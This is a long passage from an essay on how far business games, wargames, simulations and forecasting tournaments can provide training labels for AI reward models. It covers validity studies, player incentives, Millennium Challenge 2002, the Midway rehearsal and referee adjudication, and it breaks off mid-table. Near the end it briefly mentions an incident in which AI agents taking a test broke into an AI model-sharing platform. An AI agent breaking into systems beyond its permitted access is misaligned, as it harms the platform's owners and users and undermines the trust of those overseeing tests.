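The game may partly have measured general ability. Students' grades in their main subject predicted salary about as well as the game did, and students with good grades also did better in the game. But game earnings still helped to explain salaries after Wolfe and Roberts controlled for grades and scores on an English aptitude test, even though the game took up only about half of one course in a degree of more than 40.

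An earlier study by Norris and Snyder found no relationship between game results and careers. It used a simpler game, and its students played in teams, so a good player's company could still have done badly.

Wolfe and Roberts (1992), in *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games*, then studied 159 students who played in teams, and followed 142 of them for five years. This time they used teammates' rankings of one another instead of game results to predict career success. Students whose teammates ranked them highly for qualities such as leadership and influence tended to receive more promotions later, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.35. The correlations with income were weaker, and the rankings did not predict job satisfaction. This suggests that players' opinions of one another may be worth recording along with the score when collecting feedback from games.

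A border crisis can lead to a defence pact within five years, but five years is still early in a career. Few of the students in the second study had reached even middle management by then. Their salaries also depended on industry and location. Neither study measured whether any particular business decision had turned out well.

### Tests that resemble the job

Employers have much more data on a similar question. In a work sample test, a candidate does part of the job, such as repairing a radio. In an assessment centre, trained assessors typically watch candidates for management do exercises such as group discussions and role plays.

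For years, employers relied on a 1998 review that put the correlation with job performance at 0.54 for work samples and 0.37 for assessment centres. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that such figures were too high and lowered these two to 0.33 and 0.29. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, raised the figure for assessment centres to 0.33 because ratings of managers' work were less reliable than they had assumed.

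The argument is mainly about "range restriction". If a company hires only people who would do well on a test, its employees' test scores will all be similar, and the test will seem to predict little. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews took large adjustments from studies of job applicants and wrongly applied them to studies of existing employees. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) reply that range restriction may have occurred even where good data on it are lacking, and that Sackett and colleagues went too far by recommending no adjustment for studies of existing employees. If Oh and colleagues are right, the true correlations are higher than 0.33.

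Either way, these figures provide little evidence about prediction over years. About 80% of the studies behind such reviews tested people who already had the job. Those studies show that people who do well on the exercise tend to be doing well at work when they are tested.

The figures also vary between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues expect the correlation for work samples to fall below 0.21 in about one workplace in ten. Exercises based on a specific job generally predict performance better than measures of broad traits such as personality, which gives some support to making games resemble the decisions they are meant to inform.

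Commercial strategy games are further from any job. Simons, Wohlgenannt and colleagues (2020), in *Good gamers, good managers*, had 40 business students play Civilization, a game about building a society over thousands of years, and complete a series of assessment exercises. Students with high game scores were better at problem-solving and at organising and planning. But the exercises also simulated management, so the study compares one artificial task with another. If Civilization scores correlated at 0.5 with exercise scores, and exercise scores correlated at 0.33 with job performance, the correlation between the game and the job would be only about 0.17 (0.5 × 0.33), assuming the exercises captured everything the game and the job have in common.

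### What a correlation means for a comparison label

Suppose a developer takes two players, sees who did better in the game, and labels that player's decisions as better. The correlation shows how often the label would pick the person who is really the better performer. If game performance and real performance are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and are related in a straight line) with correlation *r*, the probability is

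1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

To derive the formula, we subtract one player's results from the other's, which gives a gap in the game and a gap in reality. These gaps also have correlation *r*, and the label is right when they have the same sign. If we plot one gap against the other and rescale the graph so that points are equally likely to fall in every direction from the centre, the correct labels fill two wedges. Each wedge has an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), and dividing their total angle by the full circle, 2π, gives the share of labels that are correct.

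| Evidence | Correlation | Chance that the better scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship | 0 | 50% |
| Business game earnings and salary after five years | 0.25 | 58% |
| An illustrative value | 0.30 | 60% |
| Work samples and job performance, newer estimate | 0.33 | 61% |
| An illustrative value | 0.50 | 67% |
| Work samples and job performance, older estimate | 0.54 | 68% |

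Even the older estimate gives a label that is wrong about a third of the time, so the dispute over range restriction matters less here than it might seem.

A developer can improve the labels by using only pairs of players with very different scores. At a correlation of 0.3, the label is right about 67% of the time when the scores are two standard deviations apart, although selecting strongly on an imperfect score causes its own problems. Having each player play many times also helps, because luck averages out. But if luck accounts for half the variation in single-game scores, even unlimited replays would raise the correlation only from 0.3 to 0.42, and the accuracy from 60% to 64%. The remaining errors come from differences between what the game rewards and what the job requires.

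Noisy labels are still useful if their errors are independent. If 101 judges each had a 60% chance of being right about the same pair, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Labels from 101 runs of one game don't have this advantage, because any mistake in the rules affects all of them.

### Good players and good decisions

These percentages are about people, but a comparison label usually compares two decisions. Game results can be a reasonable way to assess players without being a reliable way to assess their individual decisions.

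A game can predict which players will do well later without showing whether the decisions it rewards are wise. Suppose the neighbour in a border game always backs down when a brigade arrives. Quick-witted players notice this by the second turn and send brigades everywhere, while slower players keep calling the mediator and lose. The quick-witted players may well go on to have better careers, so a researcher who followed the players for five years would find that the game predicts success, even though it gives no evidence that sending a brigade is wise outside the game.

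Conversely, if a game had accurate rules but a lot of luck, you could tell little from one session about who was the better player. But scores averaged over thousands of replays could show quite accurately whether the brigade or the mediator was the better choice.

So the correlations from careers and hiring don't measure how accurately a game grades decisions. To measure that, researchers would need pairs of real decisions whose results are known. For example, a retail chain that had opened large shops in some towns and small ones in similar towns could enter both options into a business game and check whether the one that scored higher also made more money over the next five years. With a few hundred such pairs, researchers could count how often the game was right and wouldn't need the formula.

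### Delayed effects in simulated worlds

One argument for using games to study long-horizon decisions is that they can show players the delayed effects of their choices. Psychologists and management researchers have built simulations that do this, and people tend to do badly in them.

In the beer distribution game, which John Sterman of MIT studied in the 1980s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next, and orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Customer demand rises once, from four cases a week to eight, and then stays there. Players run short, order more, and keep ordering because the first orders haven't arrived yet, and then all the beer arrives at once. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players and found that the players' costs averaged about ten times those of a simple benchmark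 strategy.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner used much larger simulations. In one, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. In another, players tried to help the people of an imaginary African region called Tanaland. The players typically improved medical care and the food supply, the population grew, and years later there was a famine. Dörner argues in *The Logic of Failure* (1996) that people deal with the problem in front of them and neglect side effects and slow trends.

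It is less clear whether individual scores in these simulations reflect ability in real life. Sterman's experiment identified a mistake that most players make, but it did not measure how those players performed at work. The most direct evidence comes from the Tailorshop, a simulated clothing company that players run for 12 simulated months. In *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making* (2011), Danner, Hagemann and colleagues tested 158 employees of various companies and found that those who did better in the Tailorshop received better ratings from their supervisors. This is encouraging, but a supervisor's rating describes how someone works and can't show how well that person's decisions will have turned out in ten years.

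A more basic limit of compressed time is that when a game jumps ahead three years, its designers' assumptions determine what happened in between. The famine in Tanaland came from the game's equations for births, deaths and food. If the designers had assumed that families have fewer children as medical care improves, the same policy might have ended well.

The same is true of the border game. Suppose its designers decide that sending a brigade raises the neighbour's chance of signing a defence pact by ten percentage points after three years. A model could play 10,000 three-year games, or 30,000 simulated years, and learn this figure very precisely. But the figure is the designers' assumption, so the extra years would provide no evidence about real neighbours.

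Players can still learn something from such a game, because people often fail to work out what their own assumptions imply. The beer game has simple rules, yet their consequences surprise players. Practice with delays should be useful outside the game when those delays are well measured, as with shipping times or the ageing of a population. Nobody has measured the delay between sending a brigade and provoking an alliance nearly as accurately.

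### Scoring what would have happened

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for American intelligence agencies. Its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that the lessons analysts draw from past failures often rest on claims about what would have worked instead. IARPA's FOCUS programme had hundreds of people make such claims about simulations, where researchers could check and score them.

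The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who took part, describes the programme in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation with Nathan Labenz. IARPA chose the video game Civilization V because it is complex, involves chance, and lets early events shape later ones, as in real history. Teams might have to judge whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. Tetlock warns that players must be careful about applying real-world knowledge because the game has its own logic. He calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who get good at such judgments in a game will also make better ones about the real world.

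IARPA states that FOCUS helped analysts answer these questions correctly, but its summary gives no figures and doesn't say whether they improved at real-world analysis. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports related IARPA-funded research in which teams of three spent 12 hours analysing "what if" questions about one of five other simulations, including the board game Stratego. The teams' answers improved slightly when the researchers averaged each person's earlier and later estimates. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what happened in the simulation made the answers worse. The difference was tiny, but it is a reason not to assume that good forecasters are also good at answering "what if" questions.

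There is more evidence on transfer for AI models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold, then let the program play on and asked models to forecast the result. Across 30 models, accuracy on ordinary forecasts in the game correlated at 0.43 with accuracy on a benchmark of real events.

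In a larger version, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each Freeciv position 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of each event, and added a city simulator and a disease model. Across 24 models, the combined results correlated at 0.90 and 0.86 with two real-world forecasting benchmarks. But more capable models do better at almost everything, and after the researchers controlled for general capability, the remaining correlations were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The business game results have the same problem, because students with good grades tended to have both good game scores and good salaries.

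The Freeciv results also support Tetlock's warning about the game's own logic. On questions with an uncertain answer, no model did as well as a simple rule that looked up how often similar things had happened in other Freeciv games, and that knowledge doesn't help outside Freeciv. However, the models set the upper end of their long-range forecasts too low both in the game and with historical data on measles in the United States. A simulation may therefore be more useful for finding a forecaster's recurring errors than for certifying good judgment.

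An agency could test Tetlock's leap of faith by randomly assigning half of its analysts to practise on Civilization and then comparing both groups' forecasts of real events. This would measure whether the practice improves forecasting, but not directly whether analysts get better at judging what would have happened if events had gone differently, because no one would have the answers to check against.

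### Forecasts that real events settle

Forecasting tournaments can provide feedback without a designer's model because people make predictions and wait to see what happens. According to Cato Unbound, Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s and eventually studied about 280 of them. He says that when they were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% to 70% of the time. A border game might never reveal this overconfidence, because a confident player can win by guessing what the designers believe.

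IARPA later paid for much larger tournaments. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports on more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. Those forecasts concerned only 199 events, so they could be checked against at most 199 independent outcomes. They were also short-range. Tetlock says most forecasts in his IARPA work looked ahead a year or less, and none looked ahead more than about two years.

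*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests that some skill at long-range political forecasting exists and can be measured, but that it depends on the subject. A developer training a model on experts' long-range opinions could use such results to decide which experts to trust on which questions.

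These forecasts, like the news questions that Turtel and colleagues used, leave the alternatives ungraded. FOCUS could grade the alternatives for the Incas and the Swedes, but only in a world that programmers invented.

Waiting 25 years for feedback is also impractical. Tetlock and his colleagues have tried to shorten the wait by asking experts for early signs of a distant outcome. Each sign gets a "likelihood ratio", which is how many times more probable the sign is if the outcome is coming than if it isn't. Suppose the neighbour has a 10% chance of joining an alliance within ten years, and then its generals attend the larger power's military exercises this spring. If the ratio is 2.5, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2.5:9, and the chance rises to about 22%.

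Forecasters can then learn within months whether they predicted the sign correctly. But the ratio of 2.5 is an expert's opinion about how alliances form, like the ten percentage points in the border game, and a wrong ratio would make the feedback misleading. Real events can eventually expose the mistake. If generals in many countries attend such exercises and few of those countries join an alliance, the experts will have to lower the ratio, whereas a rule in a game stays the same until someone compares it with the world.

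## How players' incentives distort their choices

Even a game with accurate rules can produce misleading records, because players respond to the game as well as to the crisis it represents. A team in the border game might order an attack because the session ends at four o'clock, before the neighbour can retaliate. A real cabinet wouldn't know when its crisis will end, but the record would show only that experienced people chose to attack.

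In *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), Weuve, Perla and colleagues at the Center for Naval Analyses and the US Naval War College listed more than 50 ways in which military wargames fail. They examined each part of a game, from its objectives and scenario to its players, observers and eventual readers. Some of the failures are technical, such as wrong data or a computer model that the referees don't understand. Others come from people's motives, as when bored players cause trouble or organisations reject conclusions they find inconvenient.

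The group started from games they remembered going wrong and acknowledge that their approach is not strictly scientific. Their list is a good guide to what experienced designers worry about, but it doesn't show how often each failure happens or how much it changes players' choices.

### Losses that cost nothing

The evidence that players take more risks than ministers is weaker than it seems. We might expect them to because a minister who loses the disputed district may lose office and the people who live there may lose their homes, while losing it in a game has neither consequence.

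Economists have often compared choices about real money with choices about imaginary money. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites a review in which 26 of 36 studies found that imaginary stakes changed the typical result on at least one measure. Estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay for public goods, such as environmental services, range from 35% to 200%.

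Studies disagree about whether real money changes how much risk people take. *On the Role of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* (2023) reports no significant difference between paid and unpaid choices in four standard tasks among private investors, professional investors or students. But Barreda et al. (2011) found that people took more risks when the money was real, and that the difference grew with the stakes. If crisis games worked the same way, players would be more cautious than ministers. Nobody in these experiments stood to lose a job or a city, so they mainly show that we can't assume whether the lack of real stakes makes players too cautious or too bold.

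Fitzgerald shows that stakes can change the difference between two experimental conditions even when paid and unpaid groups make the same choices on average. Researchers sometimes wrongly conclude from equal averages that stakes don't matter. Suppose the government has a new missile in half of the border games. Among players with nothing at stake, 30% attack without the missile and 50% attack with it. Among players with something at stake, 50% attack without it and 30% attack with it. Both groups attack 40% of the time overall, but the missile has opposite effects on them. When Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments, the bias in the average and the bias in the effect sometimes had opposite signs.

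Players' incentives could make SIGNAL's comparison of two sets of weapons wrong even if players used nuclear weapons at a realistic rate. A comparison label has the same weakness because it also depends on the difference between two choices.

### Dull games, extreme options and last turns

Waiting for the mediator may be the government's best move, but it is dull for the players. Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players may want to "stir things up", and that players who feel they have no control behave in much the same way. Boredom therefore probably pushes teams towards action. League and Dawson share this view, but both groups are relying on experience and neither measured the effect. The effect isn't universal either, because players became more cautious in the Cold War games that RAND's social scientists ran.

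Curiosity pushes players towards extreme options. A game may be an official's only chance to see what happens after ordering a nuclear strike, and curiosity may help to explain the strikes in the RAND mathematicians' game. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, whose essay appears in *Wargame Pathologies*, thinks and hopes that deliberate sabotage is rare or non-existent among military players. A curious player isn't a saboteur and may be doing just what an exploratory game needs, but a strike ordered out of curiosity would still be a poor demonstration of how to handle a crisis.

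When players know which turn is last, they know the other side can't respond to it, so surprise attacks and broken promises look better than they would in a crisis that continued. If both teams expect a betrayal on the last turn, they also have less reason to keep their word on the turn before. Cooperation tends to fall near the end of laboratory games with a known number of rounds, so the evidence for this distortion is stronger than the evidence that boredom or curiosity distorts choices.

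The size of this end-of-game effect is less clear in wargames. SIGNAL's researchers found a lower rate of nuclear use when they left out the last round, but leaving out a round also removes an opportunity to use a weapon, so the lower rate doesn't show how much players were responding to the end of the game.

### Playing for points

Some players look for whatever the rules reward. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computer game that the US Navy used for training. He kept his radars off until the program switched from two-minute to 30-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were approaching, so he turned on his radars and fired at them. A model trained on his play would learn to wait for a signal that no real ship receives. The rules of this game made the officer more passive, but different rules could make a player more aggressive.

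People disagree about whether designers should tell players what counts as winning. Andrew Reddie, one of the researchers behind SIGNAL, defends win conditions in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game*. He argues that survey respondents have "no skin in the game" because they gain or lose nothing by their answers. Players who know the win conditions are arguably more likely to show how they would really respond.

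The objection is that players then pursue the designer's aims instead of a government's. Suppose that after a strike in a two-player version of SIGNAL, the attacker would lose 3 points and the victim 8. A player who wants to finish first would order the strike to gain 5 points on the victim, but a government that cared mainly about its own people would not. Real governments do care about relative power, but in the game the designer decides how much it counts.

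Leaving out the win conditions doesn't solve the problem, because players will supply their own aims. Weuve and colleagues want designers to state the aims clearly, including the ones that seem obvious. They observe that players ordered to defeat one country may do so but also start a war with a larger power, especially if they are too junior to deal with such consequences in their own jobs.

Researchers could test how much the win conditions matter in a particular game by giving some teams a different points table. If those teams made very different choices from the others, the choices would mostly reflect the points. If all the teams chose much the same way, the players were probably using their own judgment about the crisis.

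### Superiors, services and sponsors

Players in professional games also have careers to think about. According to Weuve and colleagues, players often change their behaviour when they believe officials from their own service or agency are watching, or when they know who will read the report. These changes probably favour policies the organisation already supports. In the border game, an officer whose commander is in the room may hesitate to propose a withdrawal.

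Loyalty to a military service can have a similar effect. Weuve and colleagues mention that much of the US Air Force's sense of worth depends on controlling the skies. An air force officer might therefore send aircraft to the border when a telephone call would be enough. These practitioners' observations fit what most people know of large organisations, but they don't show how often these incentives change players' choices.

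Some defence officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Department of Defense's own game staff may bias a game to avoid embarrassing its sponsor (*Defense Analysis*, 2023). Officials at one military command questioned whether an aerospace contractor had used a game it ran to promote systems that it sold, but they did not prove this.

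Downes-Martin (2014), in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, describes three groups with the power to spoil a game: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. He argues that they usually lack current expertise in game design and have an interest in the result. He gives examples from his own experience:

- **The director's superiors.** A superior and the sponsor's representative forced changes in the middle of a major game, over the director's objections. The sponsor lost information it needed, and nobody could properly compare results from before and after the change.
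- **Senior players.** A retired three-star officer redesigned a game while playing it, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it.
- **The sponsor.** Some sponsors arrive with an answer they want to promote. Others leave the planning to staff who misunderstand them. When Downes-Martin insisted on meeting one sponsor, the sponsor flatly contradicted his staff about the game's main objective.

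Downes-Martin wants directors to interview the sponsor about the game's purpose and to get senior players to accept the design before play begins. If superiors still force a change, the director should record it and its likely effects in the report. That record would matter to a developer because two moves that look comparable may have come from effectively different games.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

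The most famous dispute about interference in a wargame concerns Millennium Challenge, which US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, combining computer simulations with live troops. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, its purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, promised "free play" and said the opposing force could win.

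The scenario, set in 2007, pitted the American side, Blue, against a rogue commander in a Gulf state. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the commander and led the opposing force, Red. Van Riper explains in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that Blue issued an ultimatum and ignored two attempts to open talks, so he concluded that it was going to attack. He struck first, with missiles from land, ships and aircraft. To keep Blue from intercepting his orders, he sent the most sensitive ones by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) adds that Red also used speedboats loaded with explosives, and that 19 American ships sank within about ten minutes.

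The control group then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships. Van Riper writes that it chose the number so that Blue would have enough ships to continue. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, report that the organisers restored the fleet several times and took capabilities away from Red each time. Anderson was a member of the red team. From 29 July, the exercise director also sent orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper, who lists these among the restrictions:

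| What the organisers did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|
| Barred Red from starting major attacks at night | They had too few staff to run the game around the clock |
| Refused to let Red shoot down a transport aircraft bringing Blue's forces | They could not stop or change the computer run that handled the deployment |
| Refused to let Red use chemical weapons | It was out of character for Red's commander; later, Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise |
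| Had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could attack them | Live operations had to go ahead on schedule |
| Scripted the surrender of Red's forces on two islands | Blue could not gather enough strength to attack all four |

Kernan defended these decisions at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as though it were an exercise. In a war, Blue would have waited for a chemical cloud to clear, but it could not do so here because the organisers had some transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Kernan also questioned the sinking of the fleet. The simulation had placed Blue's ships close to shore to match the live ships, which had to stay in training lanes. Staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they were attacking civilian traffic. Kernan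 denied that the organisers had decided the result in advance, but regretted using the phrase "free play".

Restoring the fleet seems reasonable, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise a landing. But it meant that Blue's later victories were not evidence that its concepts worked against an enemy free to resist. Zenko quotes the command's admission that it had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". Anderson and Dilegge add that the people who developed the concepts also oversaw the control group and the analysis, so they could overrule embarrassing results.

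Van Riper also wanted a particular result. According to Zenko, he was a prominent sceptic of these concepts and set out to expose their weaknesses by winning outright. If Kernan was right about the simulation, the ten-minute battle is also weak evidence that a real fleet would have sunk. There is stronger evidence that Blue's staff failed to anticipate the attack, even though they had a new intelligence tool meant to help them do so. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, conceded that they had not foreseen it.

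The schedule distorted Blue's choices too. Kernan said that the organisers had forced Blue's commander into a risky raid before conditions were right, because they wanted to see how quickly his staff could plan one. The raid is therefore not evidence of the commander's appetite for risk.

A developer could use Red's first strike as an example of someone trying to win, but many of Red's orders after 29 July came from a script. A model that imitated the scripted orders would learn to switch on its radars just before an air attack. For many years, outsiders could not easily have told the two periods apart, because the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for Van Riper's report and then released only part of it (National Security Archive, 2024).

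### Remedies and the evidence for them

Designers can hide the end date. Suppose the government gains 3 points now by breaking a promise to the mediator but loses 1 point in every later turn. If the players know when the game will end, the government comes out ahead by breaking the promise on any of the last three turns. If there is instead always an 80% chance of another turn, an average of four more turns will follow (0.8/0.2), so the government should expect to lose more than it gains. At 70%, the average is only 2.3 more turns, and breaking the promise would again leave it ahead.

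The reasoning is sound, but a random ending is hard to organise. If a game has an 80% chance of continuing after each turn, it lasts five turns on average, but about one game in nine runs past ten turns (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Players may also guess when the game will end from the time of their flights home.

Rubel proposes ending some games before all their objectives are met, then starting the next game where the last one ended. Players who expect to return would then have to deal with the results of a reckless attack. This seems especially useful for long-horizon decisions, but Rubel doesn't compare teams that did and didn't expect a sequel. Officers also change posts often, so someone else may have to deal with the results.

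Organisers of most professional military games already promise not to attribute remarks to individuals. This protects players from readers of the game's report, but not from a superior in the same room. Anonymous online play can hide players' identities from superiors too, but it also removes some of the accountability that restrains real ministers. Organisers could measure how being watched by superiors changes players' decisions by having senior observers watch a random half of the teams.

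Payment has the most research behind it. Fitzgerald cites a survey of 31 studies in which real stakes almost always brought results closer to what theory predicted, though he notes that researchers have measured this inconsistently. Less random play would produce cleaner labels. But someone has to decide what to pay for, and paying players for points would give them even more reason to behave like the NAVTAG officer.

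Interviewing players about their reasons is cheaper. Downes-Martin estimates that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads, and that analysts lose it unless they collect it immediately. He has also argued that players don't always know their own reasons. Even when they do, a player protecting a favourite programme may not admit it. Players have less reason to hide that the game's approaching end led them to attack.

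### How a last-turn attack becomes a misleading label

Suppose two teams each play the government in a five-turn border game and reach the last turn in the same position. One shells the neighbour's artillery depot and finishes with 70 points, while the other calls the mediator and finishes with 60. A developer labels the shelling the better decision and uses the pair to train a reward model.

If the briefing doesn't state that this is the last turn, the reward model can't connect the attack with the end of the game. It learns to score shelling above mediation in border crises, even on the first day. Another hundred sessions with the same timetable would strengthen the error, because every team could attack on the last turn without facing a reply.

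In the debrief, the first team's defence minister says they would never have shelled the depot if there had been another turn to play. The developer therefore asks the staff to continue both games for three more turns. The neighbour retaliates against the first team and signs its defence pact. The first team's score falls to 45 and the second team's rises to 65, so the label reverses.

The new label depends on the referee's view of how the neighbour would respond, and the extra turns take staff time. The developer could instead discard every last-turn decision. That would remove a fifth of the decisions in a five-turn game, or two-fifths if turn-four decisions were also discarded because the teams had already begun preparing their final attacks.

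## Who decides whether a move succeeded

A different referee might have let the neighbour accept the loss of its depot, and the shelling would still have looked like the better decision. In an open-ended game, where players can try anything they can describe, a reward based on the outcome depends on the referee's beliefs as well as the players' actions.

### One move under four kinds of adjudication

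Suppose the government sends a brigade to the border to make the neighbour withdraw its patrols. The team claims a 60% chance of success and gives three reasons why the move should work and one why it might not. The referee rolls a 20-sided die, on which high numbers are good, and gets an 8. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, compares four methods of adjudication, which would treat this move as follows:

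- **Rigid:** A rulebook decides. It converts the claimed 60% into a target of 9, then adds 2 to the roll because the team gave two more reasons for than against. The total is 10, so the move succeeds.
- **Semi-rigid:** A referee starts from the rulebook and may adjust its numbers within limits. She thinks two of the team's reasons are really the same one, so she adds only 1. The total is 9, and the move just succeeds.
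- **Free:** A referee relies on his own judgment. He thinks governments dig in when threatened, so he sets the target at 13 and adds nothing. The move fails.
- **Panel:** Four referees separately estimate the chance of success at 40%, 55%, 65% and 80%. The median is 60%, which gives a target of 9 with nothing added, and the move fails.

The team did the same thing each time and the die showed the same number, but a developer would record two successes and two failures.

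Epstein's rigid rule is unusual because it uses the players' own estimate, whereas professional games normally take numbers, such as how fast a brigade marches, from data. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian officers' game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to work out results such as the effect of a cannon on a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires had switched to their own judgment because the rules were too slow. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, adds that semi-rigid and free adjudication became more popular as wargaming spread to other countries after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870.

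Free games are faster, but they produce weaker evidence about who would win. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, writes that referees in these games sometimes decide what situation the next turn needs, then choose battle results that would produce it. He imagines two games in which the navy loses several ships of a new type. In one, the referees assessed the ships' defences carefully. In the other, they sank the ships to see how the staff would handle the reports. A model trained on both records would learn that the ships are easy to sink, although only the first game provides any evidence of that.

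### The referee as the dominant player

In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2011) argues that referees are the dominant players in games about unfamiliar problems. In a game about ordinary combat, physics and records of past battles limit what a referee can plausibly rule. No such records exist for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. The referee has to decide what could happen, then what did happen, and then how much to tell each team, and the players can respond only to what the referee tells them.

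Referees may also know no more about the problem than the players do. Organisers often give them expert advisers, but Downes-Martin asks why advisers who understand the problem better than the players aren't playing instead. One answer is that an expert on a neighbouring country's politics could judge how that country would react without being the right person to play the government's defence minister. This answer holds only for familiar questions, such as how the neighbour's parliament votes.

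Rubel watched a referee team shape the result of a large American naval game in 2000. The game was meant to study fast decisions by commanders during the first exchanges of a war. A small cell within the control team played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide quickly. It did, so the commanders could strike first, and they won a crushing victory. The official assessment credited the victory to fast, networked command. Rubel thinks the cell's unrealistic play invalidated that conclusion, since real leaders might have taken much longer to approve the attack or might have refused.

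Downes-Martin recommends studying referees the same way as players, by recording what they believed and why they ruled as they did. He would also compare the message each team meant to send with the one its opponent received, as was done in a 2009 nuclear game at the Naval War College. He hypothesizes that people's beliefs carry over from games to real life better than their decisions do. Downes-Martin and colleagues also advise against letting a game's sponsor referee it or play the sponsor's own side, and would rather have the sponsor play the enemy.

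A developer could use a log of the referee's beliefs to find which rewards depended on a disputed assumption. If the referee wrote "the neighbour will not risk war over a depot", the developer could ask another expert whether that was likely. An expert given only a score of 70 would have no assumption to check.

### The rehearsal for Midway

The best-known story about a referee changing a result comes from May 1942, when Japanese commanders met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse an attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. The plan was Admiral Yamamoto's, and his chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, was the chief umpire.

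During the game, bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire named Okumiya rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the number of hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* was still ruled sunk, but it reappeared in the next part of the game. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

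Ugaki had a good reason for his ruling, although people usually tell this as a story about arrogance. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) points out that the bombers in the game were land-based. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway bombed from high altitude and hit nothing because they could not aim accurately at fast-moving ships. Dive bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. Rubel also considers the correction justified, since it stopped an improbable dice roll from deciding the game.

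The evidence for the story is thin. It comes from a book by Okumiya and Mitsuo Fuchida, the pilot who led the attack on Pearl Harbor, and researchers have since found that several of Fuchida's other claims were false. The museum treats Fuchida as the only eyewitness, but Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, notes that Okumiya was one of the umpires. The story therefore has two witnesses, but they wrote the book together after a defeat they had reason to blame on their superiors.

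A more dramatic version of the story has even less support. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, the officer playing the Americans ambushes the Japanese carriers much as Admiral Nimitz later did, and the umpire rules the move "impossible". *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a hobbyist's blog, traces this version to a 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer who told it second-hand. Fuchida and Okumiya don't mention it, although it would have helped their case against Ugaki. Hanson accepts it, but it seems safer to treat it as unconfirmed.

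Accounts also differ on whether the planners ignored the danger of an ambush. Rubel thinks they did. According to Hanson, Yamamoto asked what the carriers would do if American ships surprised them, and ordered their commander to keep half of his level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes. The commander did not follow this order in the battle. If Hanson is right, the rehearsal produced a useful warning, but it came from Yamamoto's question at the end and not from the score.

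Neither ruling would have made a good training label. A model trained on the nine hits would overestimate high-altitude bombers, which were nearly harmless to moving ships, and one trained on Ugaki's correction would rate the plan as safe. Ugaki was probably right about the bombs, but his ruling also removed the only sign in the score that the carriers were vulnerable. Hanson accepts that umpires sometimes need to change a result and asks them to record what they changed and why. A developer could then keep the first result as a possible warning without treating it as a forecast.

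### The same judge, asked twice

Epstein measured how much rulings change when the referee is an AI model. He used records of an exercise about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking a test for OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The exercise had seven roles, including the AI lab, a regulator and the investigators. A script supplied all their actions, 42 in each of nine games, or 378 in total.

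Epstein had different referees rule on the same actions while keeping every die roll fixed, so a changed outcome had to come from the referee. The main judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He then ran each judge again on the same actions. These are the shares of outcomes that changed:

| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
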